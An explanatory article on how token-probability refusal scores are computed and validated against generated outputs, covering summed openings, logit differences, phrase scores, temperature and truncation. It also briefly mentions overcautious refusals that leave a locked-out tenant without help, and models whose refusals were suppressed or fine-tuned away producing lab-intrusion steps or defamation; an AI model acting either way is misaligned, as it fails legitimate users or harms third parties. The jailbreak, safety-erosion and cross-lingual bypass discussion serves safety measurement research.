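# Validating log-probability propensity metrics against realized model outputs

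## What token probabilities are and why they are used to predict behaviour

A log-probability propensity metric, or token score, is a number calculated from the probabilities that a language model gives to particular pieces of text. Researchers use it as a sign of how inclined the model is to behave in some way, such as refusing a request or picking the dishonest option in a dilemma. A token score takes little compute to obtain because the model doesn't have to write an answer, but for the same reason it is only indirect evidence about the answers people will get. Validating a token score means comparing it with the realized rate, the share of the model's generated outputs that show the behaviour under stated settings.

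### How a model builds a reply

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text such as whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks and single characters. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically 50,000 to 200,000 according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without technical training. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be positive or negative, and it means little until it is compared with the logits of the other tokens. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. In Barolo's example, a model given the words "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens.

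*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support system has received a message about a refund. The system's vocabulary contains only four tokens, each standing for an action. The table shows the paper's figures and the log-probabilities calculated from them. The last two columns show the effect of temperature, a setting explained below.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 2 |
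|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.637 | −0.45 | 0.869 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.202 | −1.60 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.142 | −1.95 | 0.043 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.019 | −3.95 | 0.001 | 0.079 |

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. A certain event has a log-probability of zero, anything less likely has a negative one, and each drop of about 2.3 makes the event ten times rarer. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before it, and the product of several hundred such numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. Researchers avoid this problem by adding log-probabilities instead. Logarithms also make rare events easier to distinguish. Probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million both look like zero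 on an ordinary chart, but their log-probabilities are −6.9 and −13.8.

To produce a reply, a separate procedure called the decoder picks one token from the distribution and adds it to the end of the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text and the decoder picks again, until it picks a special end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. Each token picked becomes part of the input for all later picks, so the first token of the reply, called the opening token, can greatly affect the rest. For example, a reply that begins with "Sorry" tends to continue differently from one that begins with "Sure".

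Decoders differ in how they choose the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so in the toy case it would look up the order every time and never deny the request. Greedy decoding does not necessarily find the most probable whole reply, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because it looks only one token ahead. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the toy system would deny the request about twice in a hundred runs. Lowering the temperature before the draw concentrates probability on the most probable token, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. Between temperatures of 0.5 and 2, the chance of a denial rises from about one in a thousand to about eight in a hundred, although the logits stay the same. A model's refusal rate therefore depends on the decoding settings, which must be stated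 with it. Temperature alone never reduces a token's probability to zero, but some decoders also discard all but the most probable tokens before drawing, which makes the discarded tokens impossible.

Hydari and Iqbal distinguish calculating the probabilities, which is deterministic under controlled conditions, from decoding, which introduces the randomness. For a single next token, the calculated probabilities therefore give exactly the figure that thousands of random draws would only approach. The true probability of a refusal can't be read off in the same way, because it is the combined probability of every reply that a judge (a person, rule or model that labels outputs) would call a refusal. There are too many possible replies to add up. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 10<sup>94</sup> possible sequences of just twenty tokens. Researchers who use token scores instead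 look at a few tokens and hope that they represent the rest.

### Propensity and capability

A propensity is how likely a model is to behave in a given way in a given situation, whereas a capability is whether it can behave that way at all. For example, a model may know enough chemistry to explain how to make a poison but still decline nearly every time it is asked.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) describes propensities as "systematic tendencies" in a model's behaviour, such as biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits. In its mathematical treatment, the chance of success on a task only rises with the capability the task needs, whereas too much of a propensity can do as much damage as too little. For example, a system might choose between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is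 worth most on average, but a reckless system goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, even though both may be perfectly able to calculate the averages. Success therefore depends on the system's risk aversion falling within a range, and the width of that range varies from task to task.

An earlier post, *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, written at the start of 2024 and released as unfinished work, defines propensities as "relative priorities between different kinds of behaviors". A capability test sorts behaviour into success and failure, while a propensity test sorts it by at least one feature unrelated to ability, such as honesty. In an example the post quotes from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, GPT-3.5 usually declined requests for harmful or discriminatory content, but users could get such content out of it with a "jailbreak", a prompt built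 to defeat the model's safeguards. The model was therefore capable of producing the content but tended not to. The post uses "priorities" to describe actions, not motivations, which is a useful restriction because a probability is not evidence of a motive.

The post also notes that many supposed propensities depend heavily on capability. If a model becomes more competent while its inclination to help stays the same, its measured helpfulness will still go up. Token scores have the same problem. A very low probability on working malicious code might mean that the model has a strong tendency to decline, or only that it cannot write the code.

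These definitions differ slightly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues treat a propensity as a trait, measured on a scale, that a model keeps across tasks, and they estimate it from the answers the model selects on many questions. Token scores usually apply to a single prompt. The narrower, situation-specific definition is more practical for validation because it can be proved wrong by running the same prompt several hundred times and counting how often the behaviour occurs.

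### Why researchers use token scores

The most obvious reason to use token probabilities is that they take less computation than generating replies. A model runs once for each new token, in what is known as a forward pass, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes, and a judge must then read the result. To estimate a rate, researchers need many replies to every prompt. Scoring the opening token takes one pass. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a study of the internal mechanism behind refusals, describes generating and judging a full reply as the most accurate method, but one that takes a lot of computation with large models and long lists of instructions. The researchers instead add up the probabilities of the few tokens with which a given model usually begins a refusal.

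Token probabilities at the start of a reply may predict a refusal because refusals are formulaic. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) relies on the same regularity, generating only a handful of tokens to detect whether a refusal is under way. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) propose to save computing costs by reading the probabilities for the opening token and cutting off boilerplate replies before the model writes them. They could get log-probabilities for only the top 20 tokens from the commercial models they used, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Reasoning models posed another problem because they write out their working before they answer, so the opening token is not the start of the answer. Inserting an empty block of thinking solved this, but it measures the model in a situation that ordinary users would seldom create.

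Token probabilities also carry more information than a single reply. Suppose that two prompts both draw a refusal, but the probability of a refusing opening is 0.99 for one and 0.55 for the other. The replies look alike, even though the second refusal was far less certain. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that any one output either shows a behaviour or does not, whereas the probability behind it is continuous. A continuous number lets researchers detect small shifts after a change to the prompt or the training, and it suits statistical methods that need a graded quantity to predict. For instance, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't" as a proxy for the tendency to refuse. Repeated sampling also produces a graded number, and the only advantage of token probabilities over it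 is that they take less compute.

Sampling becomes impractical when a behaviour is very rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output on each. It will produce one such output a day on average, but a tester would need about three million replies to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), plain sampling is infeasible for probabilities between 10<sup>−5</sup> and 10<sup>−9</sup>. Reading a token probability of 10<sup>−9</sup>, by contrast, takes no more work than reading one of 0.5.

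Jones and colleagues measure the probability of one particular harmful sentence in a single pass, but they warn that this probability may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions. A model can word the same instructions in many ways, and the risk depends on the combined probability of all of them.

### Three inferences from a score to harm

Arguing from a token score to real-world danger requires three inferences: from the score to the text the model generates, from that text to harmful content, and from harmful content to harm. Each needs its own evidence. For example, if a person says they are locked out of their flat and asks how to open the front door without the key, a model might answer, or refuse because a burglar could ask the same thing.

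A researcher might find that a model gives "I" a probability of 0.7 as the first token of its reply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* treats that token as the sign of a refusal for one of Google's small Gemma models, because the model's refusals generally begin with "I cannot". But "I" can also begin a helpful reply, such as "I'm sorry you're stuck outside, here is what to try". Even if every reply that opened with "I" were a refusal and every other reply an answer, what users see would depend on the decoding method. Greedy decoding would produce a refusal every time, while sampling at temperature 1 would produce an answer 30% of the time. A reply can also begin as a refusal and then comply. The same paper includes an example, from a model whose refusals the researchers had deliberately suppressed, in which the reply first declines to help with unauthorised access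 to a laboratory and then outlines the steps.

A model complies when it attempts what the person asked instead of declining. A harmful response is one whose content a stated rubric counts as harmful. A researcher who has the full text and sees that the model complied must still determine whether the response is harmful. "Ring your landlord, check the back window, then call a locksmith" is compliance, but it is hard to imagine a rubric that would count it as harmful. The model may also explain how to pick the lock and get it wrong. The refusal study has a cruder example of this, a tutorial for a "bomb" made from such things as baking soda and Epsom salt. It contains no refusal phrase, and a safety classifier labelled it safe. The classification can also depend on the rubric, since accurate lock-picking instructions may be a hobbyist's guide under one and assistance with burglary under another.

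Even when the instructions are accurate and the rubric flags them, they may not lead to harm in the world. If the person asking is the tenant, they get into their own home. A burglar would need tools and practice, could probably find the same instructions in a video, and might break a window instead. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) observes that harms generally do not follow immediately from a system's outputs but depend on how it interacts with its surroundings. Conversely, a refusal scores as perfectly safe but may leave a parent locked out with a small child alone inside. If the model controls a smart lock, however, its output can have almost immediate consequences because it can open the door.

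Suppose a million people ask a model how to pick a lock, and 300,000 receive an answer. If a third of those answers contain instructions that work, and one in 10,000 people who receive working instructions is a burglar who gets in only because of them, there will be ten burglaries. If that last fraction is one in 100,000, there will be one. An opening-token score can, at best, help estimate how many people receive an answer.

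## How refusal and compliance scores are calculated

Two researchers can test the same model on the same prompt and report quite different chances of a refusal, because they look for different words and combine the probabilities differently. Suppose that someone sends a borderline request and the model gives these probabilities to the opening token of its reply:

| "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Here" | "The" | One other token |
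|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The main ways to score refusal are to add up the probabilities of typical refusal openings, compare two tokens, or calculate the probability of a whole phrase such as "I'm sorry". The estimated chance of a refusal ranges from 0.54 to 0.84, depending on the formula.

### Adding up refusal openings

The refusal probability in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* is the sum of the probabilities p<sub>t</sub> of a set R of opening tokens, and the paper's "refusal metric" is the log-odds of that sum:

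P<sub>refusal</sub> = Σ<sub>t in R</sub> p<sub>t</sub>

refusal metric = ln( P<sub>refusal</sub> / (1 − P<sub>refusal</sub>) )

If R contains "I" and "Sorry", the refusal probability in the example is 0.62 + 0.08 = 0.70 and the log-odds are ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and positive values mean a refusal opening is more likely than not. For a single prompt, the log-odds contain the same information as the probability, but they spread out values near 0 and 1. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by 0.009, but their log-odds differ by 2.3.

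In the refusal study, R holds only one token for the Gemma, Yi, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, the "I" of "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". For Qwen it also holds the "As" of "As an AI". Each model family has its own set because the families phrase refusals and number tokens differently. The "I" is token 40 in Llama 3's vocabulary, 306 in Llama 2's and 235285 in Gemma's, so using one model's number with another would give the probability of an unrelated token.

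The researchers used the metric mainly for screening. They dropped harmful prompts that scored below zero and harmless prompts that scored above it. They also used the average score to choose among many candidate interventions on the models' internal activity, all meant to stop the models from refusing. With the chosen intervention in place, the average log-odds on harmful prompts ranged from −4.2 for the largest Qwen model to −14.4 for the smallest Gemma, or probabilities of about 1.4% and one in two million. For the main results, they generated replies of up to 512 tokens and judged the text. The prompts left after screening would be a poor sample for validating the metric, because the researchers had already removed the harmful prompts on which it predicted no refusal.

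Later work uses the formula with little change. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply it to models that accept images as well as text, with "Sorry" and "I" among the refusal tokens. They wanted a model that answers questions on a chosen subject, such as biology, and declines everything else. In one test, they supplied an image with no text to see how far the image alone moved the model towards refusing. They credit the formula to the 2024 refusal study and to a paper by Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) on reducing false refusals.

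Yang and colleagues' use of the score may be circular. They constructed the intervention from the model's internal activity after a ready-made refusal such as "Sorry,", so it may raise the probability of the word "Sorry" more than it raises the tendency to decline. A score that counts "Sorry" can't separate the two effects. Yang and colleagues sensibly also had people and a second language model judge the generated replies.

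The weakness of any summed score is the choice of R. In the example, the formula counts all of the 0.12 on "The" and the unnamed token as compliance, although a refusal could begin "The details of that process are not something I can share". Many vocabularies also have separate entries for "Sorry", "sorry" and "Sorry" with a space in front, and a set that includes only one of them misses the others. If a vocabulary splits "Unfortunately" into "Un" and "fortunately", adding "Un" to R also counts replies that begin "Unscrew the panel" as refusals.

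Another option is to list compliance openings too and calculate the refusal share among the listed tokens. With "Sure" and "Here" as the compliance openings, the example gives 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.12 + 0.06) = 0.80. Renormalizing this way assumes that the missing 0.12 splits between refusal and compliance in the same proportions as the rest. That is reasonable if the missing tokens are mostly variant spellings, but much less so if they begin clarifying questions. The renormalized score also does not show how much probability the listed tokens had. It would still be 0.80 if all four were a hundred times less likely, so it means little unless the researcher also reports their total probability.

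### Comparing two tokens

The smallest possible comparison is between one token that stands for the behaviour and one that stands for its opposite. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, define a "logit-difference propensity" for questions with two permitted answers:

m<sub>LD</sub> = logit(y<sub>+</sub>) − logit(y<sub>−</sub>)

Here y<sub>+</sub> is the answer that shows the trait under study and y<sub>−</sub> is the other answer. Softmax divides both tokens' exponentiated logits by the same total, which cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, so the logit difference equals ln(p<sub>+</sub>/p<sub>−</sub>). In the example, the logit difference between "I" and "Sure" is ln(0.62/0.12) = 1.64. If those were the only two tokens, "I" would have a probability of 0.84.

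Tan and colleagues used the difference score to test steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Each prompt contained a question or statement and two options labelled A and B, though in some datasets the options were "Yes" and "No". The researchers measured the score at several steering strengths, fitted a straight line, and used its slope to measure how well the steering worked. A positive score means that the model favours the trait on a forced read, which treats the most likely permitted answer as the model's answer whether or not the model would have written any of the permitted answers.

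The letters can distort the score. Suppose a model favours "A" by 1.5 regardless of what the options contain, and favours the trait by 0.5. It will score 2.0 when the trait is option A and −1.0 when it is option B. Tan and colleagues therefore randomized which letter stood for the trait, so that this kind of preference cancels in the average, though any single prompt can still give the wrong sign. Even with this randomization, steering worked better in some datasets when the trait was option A and in others when it was option B, and "Yes" and "No" caused similar differences. In several datasets, steering moved the score in the wrong direction on almost half of the prompts.

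As Tan and colleagues point out, the logit difference and the two-way probability always put single prompts in the same order, because one rises whenever the other does. Averages over several prompts can be ordered differently. If one model has logit differences of 6 and −1 on two prompts and another has 1 and 1, the first has the higher average difference (2.5 against 1) but the lower average two-way probability (0.63 against 0.73). A few extreme prompts can dominate an average of logit differences or log-odds. The average probability is more natural to compare with a realized rate, which is also an average over replies.

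*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction for refusals, with "I" as the safe token and "Sure" as the unsafe one. The method removes examples from a fine-tuning dataset that would damage a model's safety training. To do this, it needs a score with a gradient, meaning that one can calculate how the score would change with a small change to each of the model's weights. A difference between two logits has a gradient, unlike a count of refusals. Hu and colleagues calculate this difference for a single harmful prompt and check whether training on each example would lower it.

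They chose "I" and "Sure" by tracking how three models' most likely first tokens changed during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, "I" was the most likely first token on every harmful prompt for two Llama models and on about 85% for a Qwen model. As they trained the models on 100 examples, some of them harmful, "Sure" replaced "I" almost completely, within 10 to 15 steps for two of the models and 20 to 25 for the other. This is good evidence that the pair suits those models and that kind of training, but it may not suit others. In the 2024 refusal study, a Llama 3 model whose refusals had been suppressed wrote a defamatory article about a US president that began with the asterisks of a bold headline. A score based on "Sure" would not directly measure the probability of that kind of opening.

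In the example, suppose that 0.10 of the probability moves from "Sure" to "Here", perhaps because a new version of the model is a little less chatty. The refusal openings still total 0.70, but the difference in log-probability between "I" and "Sure" rises from 1.64 to 3.43. A researcher who looked only at the difference would wrongly conclude that the model had become much more likely to refuse.

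An obvious objection to the pair is that "I" can begin an offer to help as well as a refusal. Hu and colleagues tested this by adding "I can help with this." to the start of every harmful training example. The share of replies to harmful test questions that lacked a refusal phrase was 4% before fine-tuning, 100% after fine-tuning without a filter, and 7% after fine-tuning with their filter. They also found that the logit for "Sure" rose during training even though the examples didn't use the word. However, the filter takes its gradients from the original model, for which "I" nearly always begins a refusal. The result therefore supports using the score to sort training data, but is weaker evidence of how to interpret the score on a model that has already learned to open with "I can help".

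### Scoring whole phrases

A researcher can reduce the ambiguity of "I" by looking at what comes next. Suppose that after "I" the model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.50, "'m" 0.30 and "can" 0.20, and that after "I'm" it gives "sorry" 0.80 and "happy" 0.20. The log-probability of a phrase is then a sum over its tokens:

ln P(phrase) = ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2, given token 1) + …

"I cannot" then has a probability of 0.62 × 0.50 = 0.31, or −1.17 as a logarithm, and "I'm sorry" has 0.62 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.15, or −1.91. Together with the 0.08 for "Sorry", the refusal phrases add up to 0.54. This is 0.16 less than the opening-token sum of 0.70, which also counted replies that begin "I can" or "I'm happy" and probably go on to help. Scoring whole phrases adds little computation, since a model can score every token of a given phrase in a single pass.

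Scoring phrases requires a longer list of variants. "I cannot" and "I can't" are different sequences of tokens, and so are "can't" with a straight apostrophe and "can't" with a curly one. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* relies on the single phrase "I can't", and that phrase would miss every refusal in the example. A researcher can add up the probabilities of several phrases, but only if no phrase is the beginning of another. Adding the probabilities of "I'm sorry" and "I'm sorry, but" would count some replies twice.

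Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, use phrase scores to examine whether safety training done mostly in English carries over to Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters harmful questions in each language, both in literal translation and rewritten to fit the local culture. They considered language models too unreliable as judges in these languages, so instead of having one label the replies they scored a fixed list of refusals in English and the target languages, such as "I'm sorry" and the Swahili "Samahani". They report two scores, where y<sub>i</sub> is a phrase on the list, x is the prompt and |y<sub>i</sub>| is the number of tokens in the phrase:

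P<sub>refusal</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> P(y<sub>i</sub> | x)

SLL = max<sub>i</sub> [ ln P(y<sub>i</sub> | x) / |y<sub>i</sub>| ]

The refusal probability averaged 1.05% for the literal translations and 1.15% for the culturally adapted questions. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models fail to begin a refusal more than 98.8% of the time, but the formula does not support this because the probability of the listed phrases is only a lower limit on the probability of a refusal. When they asked a Llama model in Swahili for help opening a fake bank account, its reply began "Sina uwezo" and said that it was not able to open accounts. A list with only "I'm sorry" and "Samahani" would not count that reply as a refusal.

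A low refusal score does not mean that a model complied. When asked in Amharic for antidepressants, a Mistral model repeated strings that were not real words. A Qwen model responded to a Twi question by apologizing in French and saying that the question seemed to be in Wolof. That apology would not match a list of refusal phrases in English and Twi. If the researchers had added the French for "I'm sorry" to the list, they would have counted a failure to understand as a refusal. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that unexpected language changes and garbled output affect their scores.

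The second score, the normalized sequence log-likelihood (SLL), takes the best phrase on the list and divides its log-probability by its length in tokens. This is meant to make languages comparable, because longer phrases tend to have lower probabilities and the models' vocabularies break Amharic words into more tokens than English ones. But the division creates a bias toward longer stock phrases, because the end of a stock phrase is easy to predict once the model has begun it. In the example, "I cannot" has an average log-probability of −0.59 per token. If "help", "with" and "that" follow it with probabilities of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.80, the average for "I cannot help with that" is −0.40. The longer phrase gets the better score even though it is less than half as likely.

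This may explain an oddity in the African-language results. On the literal translations, Amharic has a higher normalized score than Hausa (−1.28 against −1.56), but Hausa's summed refusal probability is about twenty times higher than Amharic's (3.57% against 0.18%). The two measures therefore disagree about which language draws more refusals. The summed probability corresponds to the share of generated replies that begin with a listed phrase. Oppong and colleagues prefer the normalized score for comparing languages, but it isn't the probability of any event, so no share of replies should be expected to match it.

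### Access to the probabilities

Anyone who can download a model and run it can calculate all of these scores, and the studies described above all used such open-weight models. Users usually access a commercial model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send it requests, and the company decides which probabilities to return.

| Score | Result in the example | What the researcher needs |
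|---|---|---|
| Sum of refusal openings | 0.70 | Probabilities of the listed refusal tokens at the first position |
| Log-odds of that sum | 0.85 | The same |
| Refusal share of listed openings | 0.80 | Probabilities of the listed refusal and compliance tokens |
| "I" minus "Sure" | 1.64 | Log-probabilities of both tokens; for *GradShield*, the model's weights as well |
| Sum of refusal phrases | 0.54 | Probabilities for each token of phrases that the researcher supplies |
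| Best phrase per token ("I cannot") | −0.59 | The same |

APIs that return probabilities often give only the few most likely tokens. A post in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows a working request for the top 20 from GPT-4.1 nano. Twenty tokens are usually enough to sum the probabilities of refusal openings. If the twentieth token has a probability of 0.001, any missing token has at most that, so leaving it out hardly changes the total. Missing tokens matter much more for a difference in log-probability. With the same cutoff of 0.001, if a model gives "I" a probability of 0.98 and "Sure" is not among the top 20, the researcher knows only that the difference is at least 6.9. Phrase scores are harder still to obtain, because an API that reports probabilities only for text the model has just generated cannot score a refusal that the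 model didn't write.

OpenAI has become more restrictive with its reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, does not support log-probabilities, and no entry up to November 5 reverses this. The model doesn't accept custom values for temperature or for top_p, a setting that discards unlikely tokens, and users can't turn its reasoning off. Researchers can still generate replies and count refusals, but only under OpenAI's chosen decoding settings.

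The previous generation gave more access to log-probabilities, though unreliably. In a thread from March 2026, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported tests of GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-codex and 5.4 with reasoning turned off. All four returned the log-probability of the token that the model had picked. When the testers asked for two or more alternatives at each position, GPT-5.1 supplied up to five but the other three returned a server error. The picked token alone is of little use for a token score. If the model picks "I" with probability 0.62, the researcher doesn't learn the probability of "Sure". A later post reports that GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 alternatives, while its smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini, still failed. In January 2026, another user found that the log-probabilities came back empty whenever a request forced the reply into a fixed format, which is a common way to make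 a model choose among set answers (*GPT-5.1/5.2*).

The position is less clear for models released after GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, reasoning can't be turned off for GPT-6.1 Sol, but according to OpenAI's *gpt 6 astra* page, it can be for GPT-6.1 Terra. With reasoning off, the first token of Terra's reply would at least be the start of an answer, but the API may still not return that token's probability.

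Access to log-probabilities from Google's models has depended on the interface. Kainan and Zychlinski could get them from Gemini 2.0 Flash. But in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting them through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface, and a reply confirmed that this interface did not yet support them. A study that compares token scores across companies therefore has to record the model version, interface and date, since any of these can determine whether the scores are available.

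## What next-token probabilities imply about decoded text

An opening-token score describes only the first token of a reply that may be several hundred tokens long. To infer from this score how the model will behave across the whole reply, a researcher also needs to know what the model tends to write after each possible opening and how the decoder chooses tokens.

### Splitting a behaviour by opening token

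Let x be the prompt and y a complete reply of n tokens, the last of which is the end marker. If the decoder samples at temperature 1 and discards nothing, the probability of the reply is the product of its token probabilities:

P(y | x) = p(y<sub>1</sub> | x) × p(y<sub>2</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>) × … × p(y<sub>n</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub> … y<sub>n−1</sub>)

Now let B be the set of all replies that a judge would label as showing some behaviour, such as giving harmful content. The model can produce only one reply at a time, so the probabilities of the replies in B add up:

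P(B | x) = Σ<sub>y in B</sub> P(y | x)

These replies are too numerous to list, but each has exactly one opening token t, so the law of total probability gives

P(B | x) = Σ<sub>t</sub> p(t | x) × P(B | x, t)

The first factor is the probability of the opening token. The second is the rate of the behaviour among replies that begin with that token. This rate is a sum over a huge number of continuations, so researchers have to estimate it, either by generating text or by using the methods for rare behaviours described in a later section. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) applies the same sum at every position in a reply.

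The table continues the example from the previous section, with invented rates of harmful responses after each kind of opening. The last two columns show the effect of a lower temperature, which the next subsection explains.

| Opening | Probability | Rate of harmful responses after it | Contribution | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Contribution at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal ("I", "Sorry") | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.939 | 0.019 |
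| Compliance ("Sure", "Here") | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.108 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Other ("The", one other token) | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.158 | 1.000 | 0.050 |

The model gives a harmful response 15.8% of the time. A researcher who assumed that every reply without a refusal opening was harmful would have predicted 30%. Just over two thirds of the harmful responses come from compliance openings, although the probability of a compliance opening is less than a fifth.

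Suppose that r is the total probability of the refusal openings, a is the rate of harmful responses after them and b is the average rate after all other openings. The sum then reduces to a straight line:

P(B | x) = b − (b − a) × r

In the example, a is 0.02 and b is 0.144/0.30 = 0.48, so the rate of harmful responses is 0.48 − 0.46r. Each extra 0.10 of refusal probability lowers this rate by 4.6 percentage points. If a and b were equal, r would drop out of the formula, and even a refusal score of 0.99 would give no information about harmful responses. An opening-token score is informative only to the extent that the behaviour is more common after some openings than others.

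The values of a and b also vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose a second prompt is nearly innocuous, with a refusal score of only 0.40 but a harmful-response rate of just 0.05 after the other openings. Its overall rate of harmful responses is 0.40 × 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 3.8%. The second prompt looks riskier than the first if we compare only refusal scores, but it produces about a quarter as many harmful responses.

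The opening of a reply can be a very good guide to whether it is a refusal, as opposed to whether it contains harmful content. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that all 300 refusals from Qwen2.5-Omni in its sample open with "I'm", while none of the 180 compliant answers begins with "I". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) finds a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B's answers to open-ended questions about biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. The large majority of refusals began with "I", but almost none of the other answers did. Those most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%).

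These counts give the share of refusals that begin with "I", but the formula requires the share of replies beginning with "I" that are refusals. The difference matters when refusals are rare. Suppose 95% of refusals and 2% of other replies begin with "I". If half of all replies are refusals, a reply that begins with "I" is a refusal 98% of the time. If only 1% of replies are refusals, as might be true for everyday questions, the figure falls to 32%. A token that reliably indicates refusal on harmful prompts can therefore be a poor indicator on harmless ones.

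### Temperature

A temperature of τ raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling, which in the example raises the share of refusal openings from 0.70 to 0.94. If the rate of harmful responses after each opening stays the same, the overall rate falls from 15.8% to about 5.0%. Under the same assumption, a temperature of 2 would raise the overall rate to about 24%. In practice, the decoder applies the temperature to every later token too, so the rates after each opening would also change, by amounts that can't be calculated from the opening-token probabilities.

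The calculation has to start from individual tokens. Squaring the three group totals (0.70, 0.18 and 0.12) incorrectly gives 6.3%. Squaring shrinks a group's share more when its probability is spread over several tokens, and probability is split more evenly between "Sure" and "Here" than between "I" and "Sorry". Readers therefore can't work out the refusal probability at another temperature from a paper that reports only the summed figure.

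Like greedy decoding, a low temperature does not necessarily favour the most probable complete replies. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature token by token differs from sharpening the distribution over whole texts. To adapt their two-token example to refusals, suppose a model has only three possible replies: a compliant one that begins with "Sure", with probability 0.40, and two differently worded refusals that begin with "I", with probability 0.30 each. The compliant reply is the most probable single text, but "I" is the most probable opening, at 0.60. Squaring and renormalising the probabilities of whole replies would raise the compliant one to 0.47. A temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 0.31, because it squares and renormalises the first-token probabilities, 0.40 and 0.60, before the 0.60 is split between the two refusals.

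In tests on real models, higher temperatures made behaviour less consistent, but not always less safe. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. On average, 7.8% of prompts received different labels on different seeds at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1. Yet the compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the replies may have become less coherent. Another possible explanation, based on the formula, is that a higher temperature moves probability away from the most likely opening. This produces more compliance on prompts the model usually refuses and more refusals on prompts it usually answers, and the two effects can cancel in an average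 over many prompts.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* isolates the first effect by using only prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding. Across seven models, 91.9% of replies to these prompts were still coherent refusals at temperature 2. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal on each sample, about 57% would lose it at least once in ten. The comparison is loose because the 8.1% includes incoherent replies, but it suggests that most of the lost refusals come from a minority of prompts, which an average refusal score would not identify.

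### Truncation

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* uses a simple calculation to show why many decoders discard unlikely tokens. If implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, a sampler will almost certainly pick at least one of them over 500 tokens, and everything after it will build on the mistake. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) defines the two main truncation methods: top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

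In the running example, the tokens from most to least likely are "I" (0.62), "Sure" (0.12), "Sorry" (0.08), "The" (0.07), "Here" (0.06) and the unnamed token (0.05). With p = 0.8, the decoder keeps the first three and rescales their probabilities. If the rate of harmful responses after each opening stays the same, the overall rate falls from 15.8% to 10.5%. With p = 0.7, the decoder also discards "Sorry", and the rate rises to 11.4%. With p = 0.6, only "I" remains, and the rate drops to 2%. Stricter truncation can therefore make harmful responses more common if the next token it removes is one that begins a refusal.

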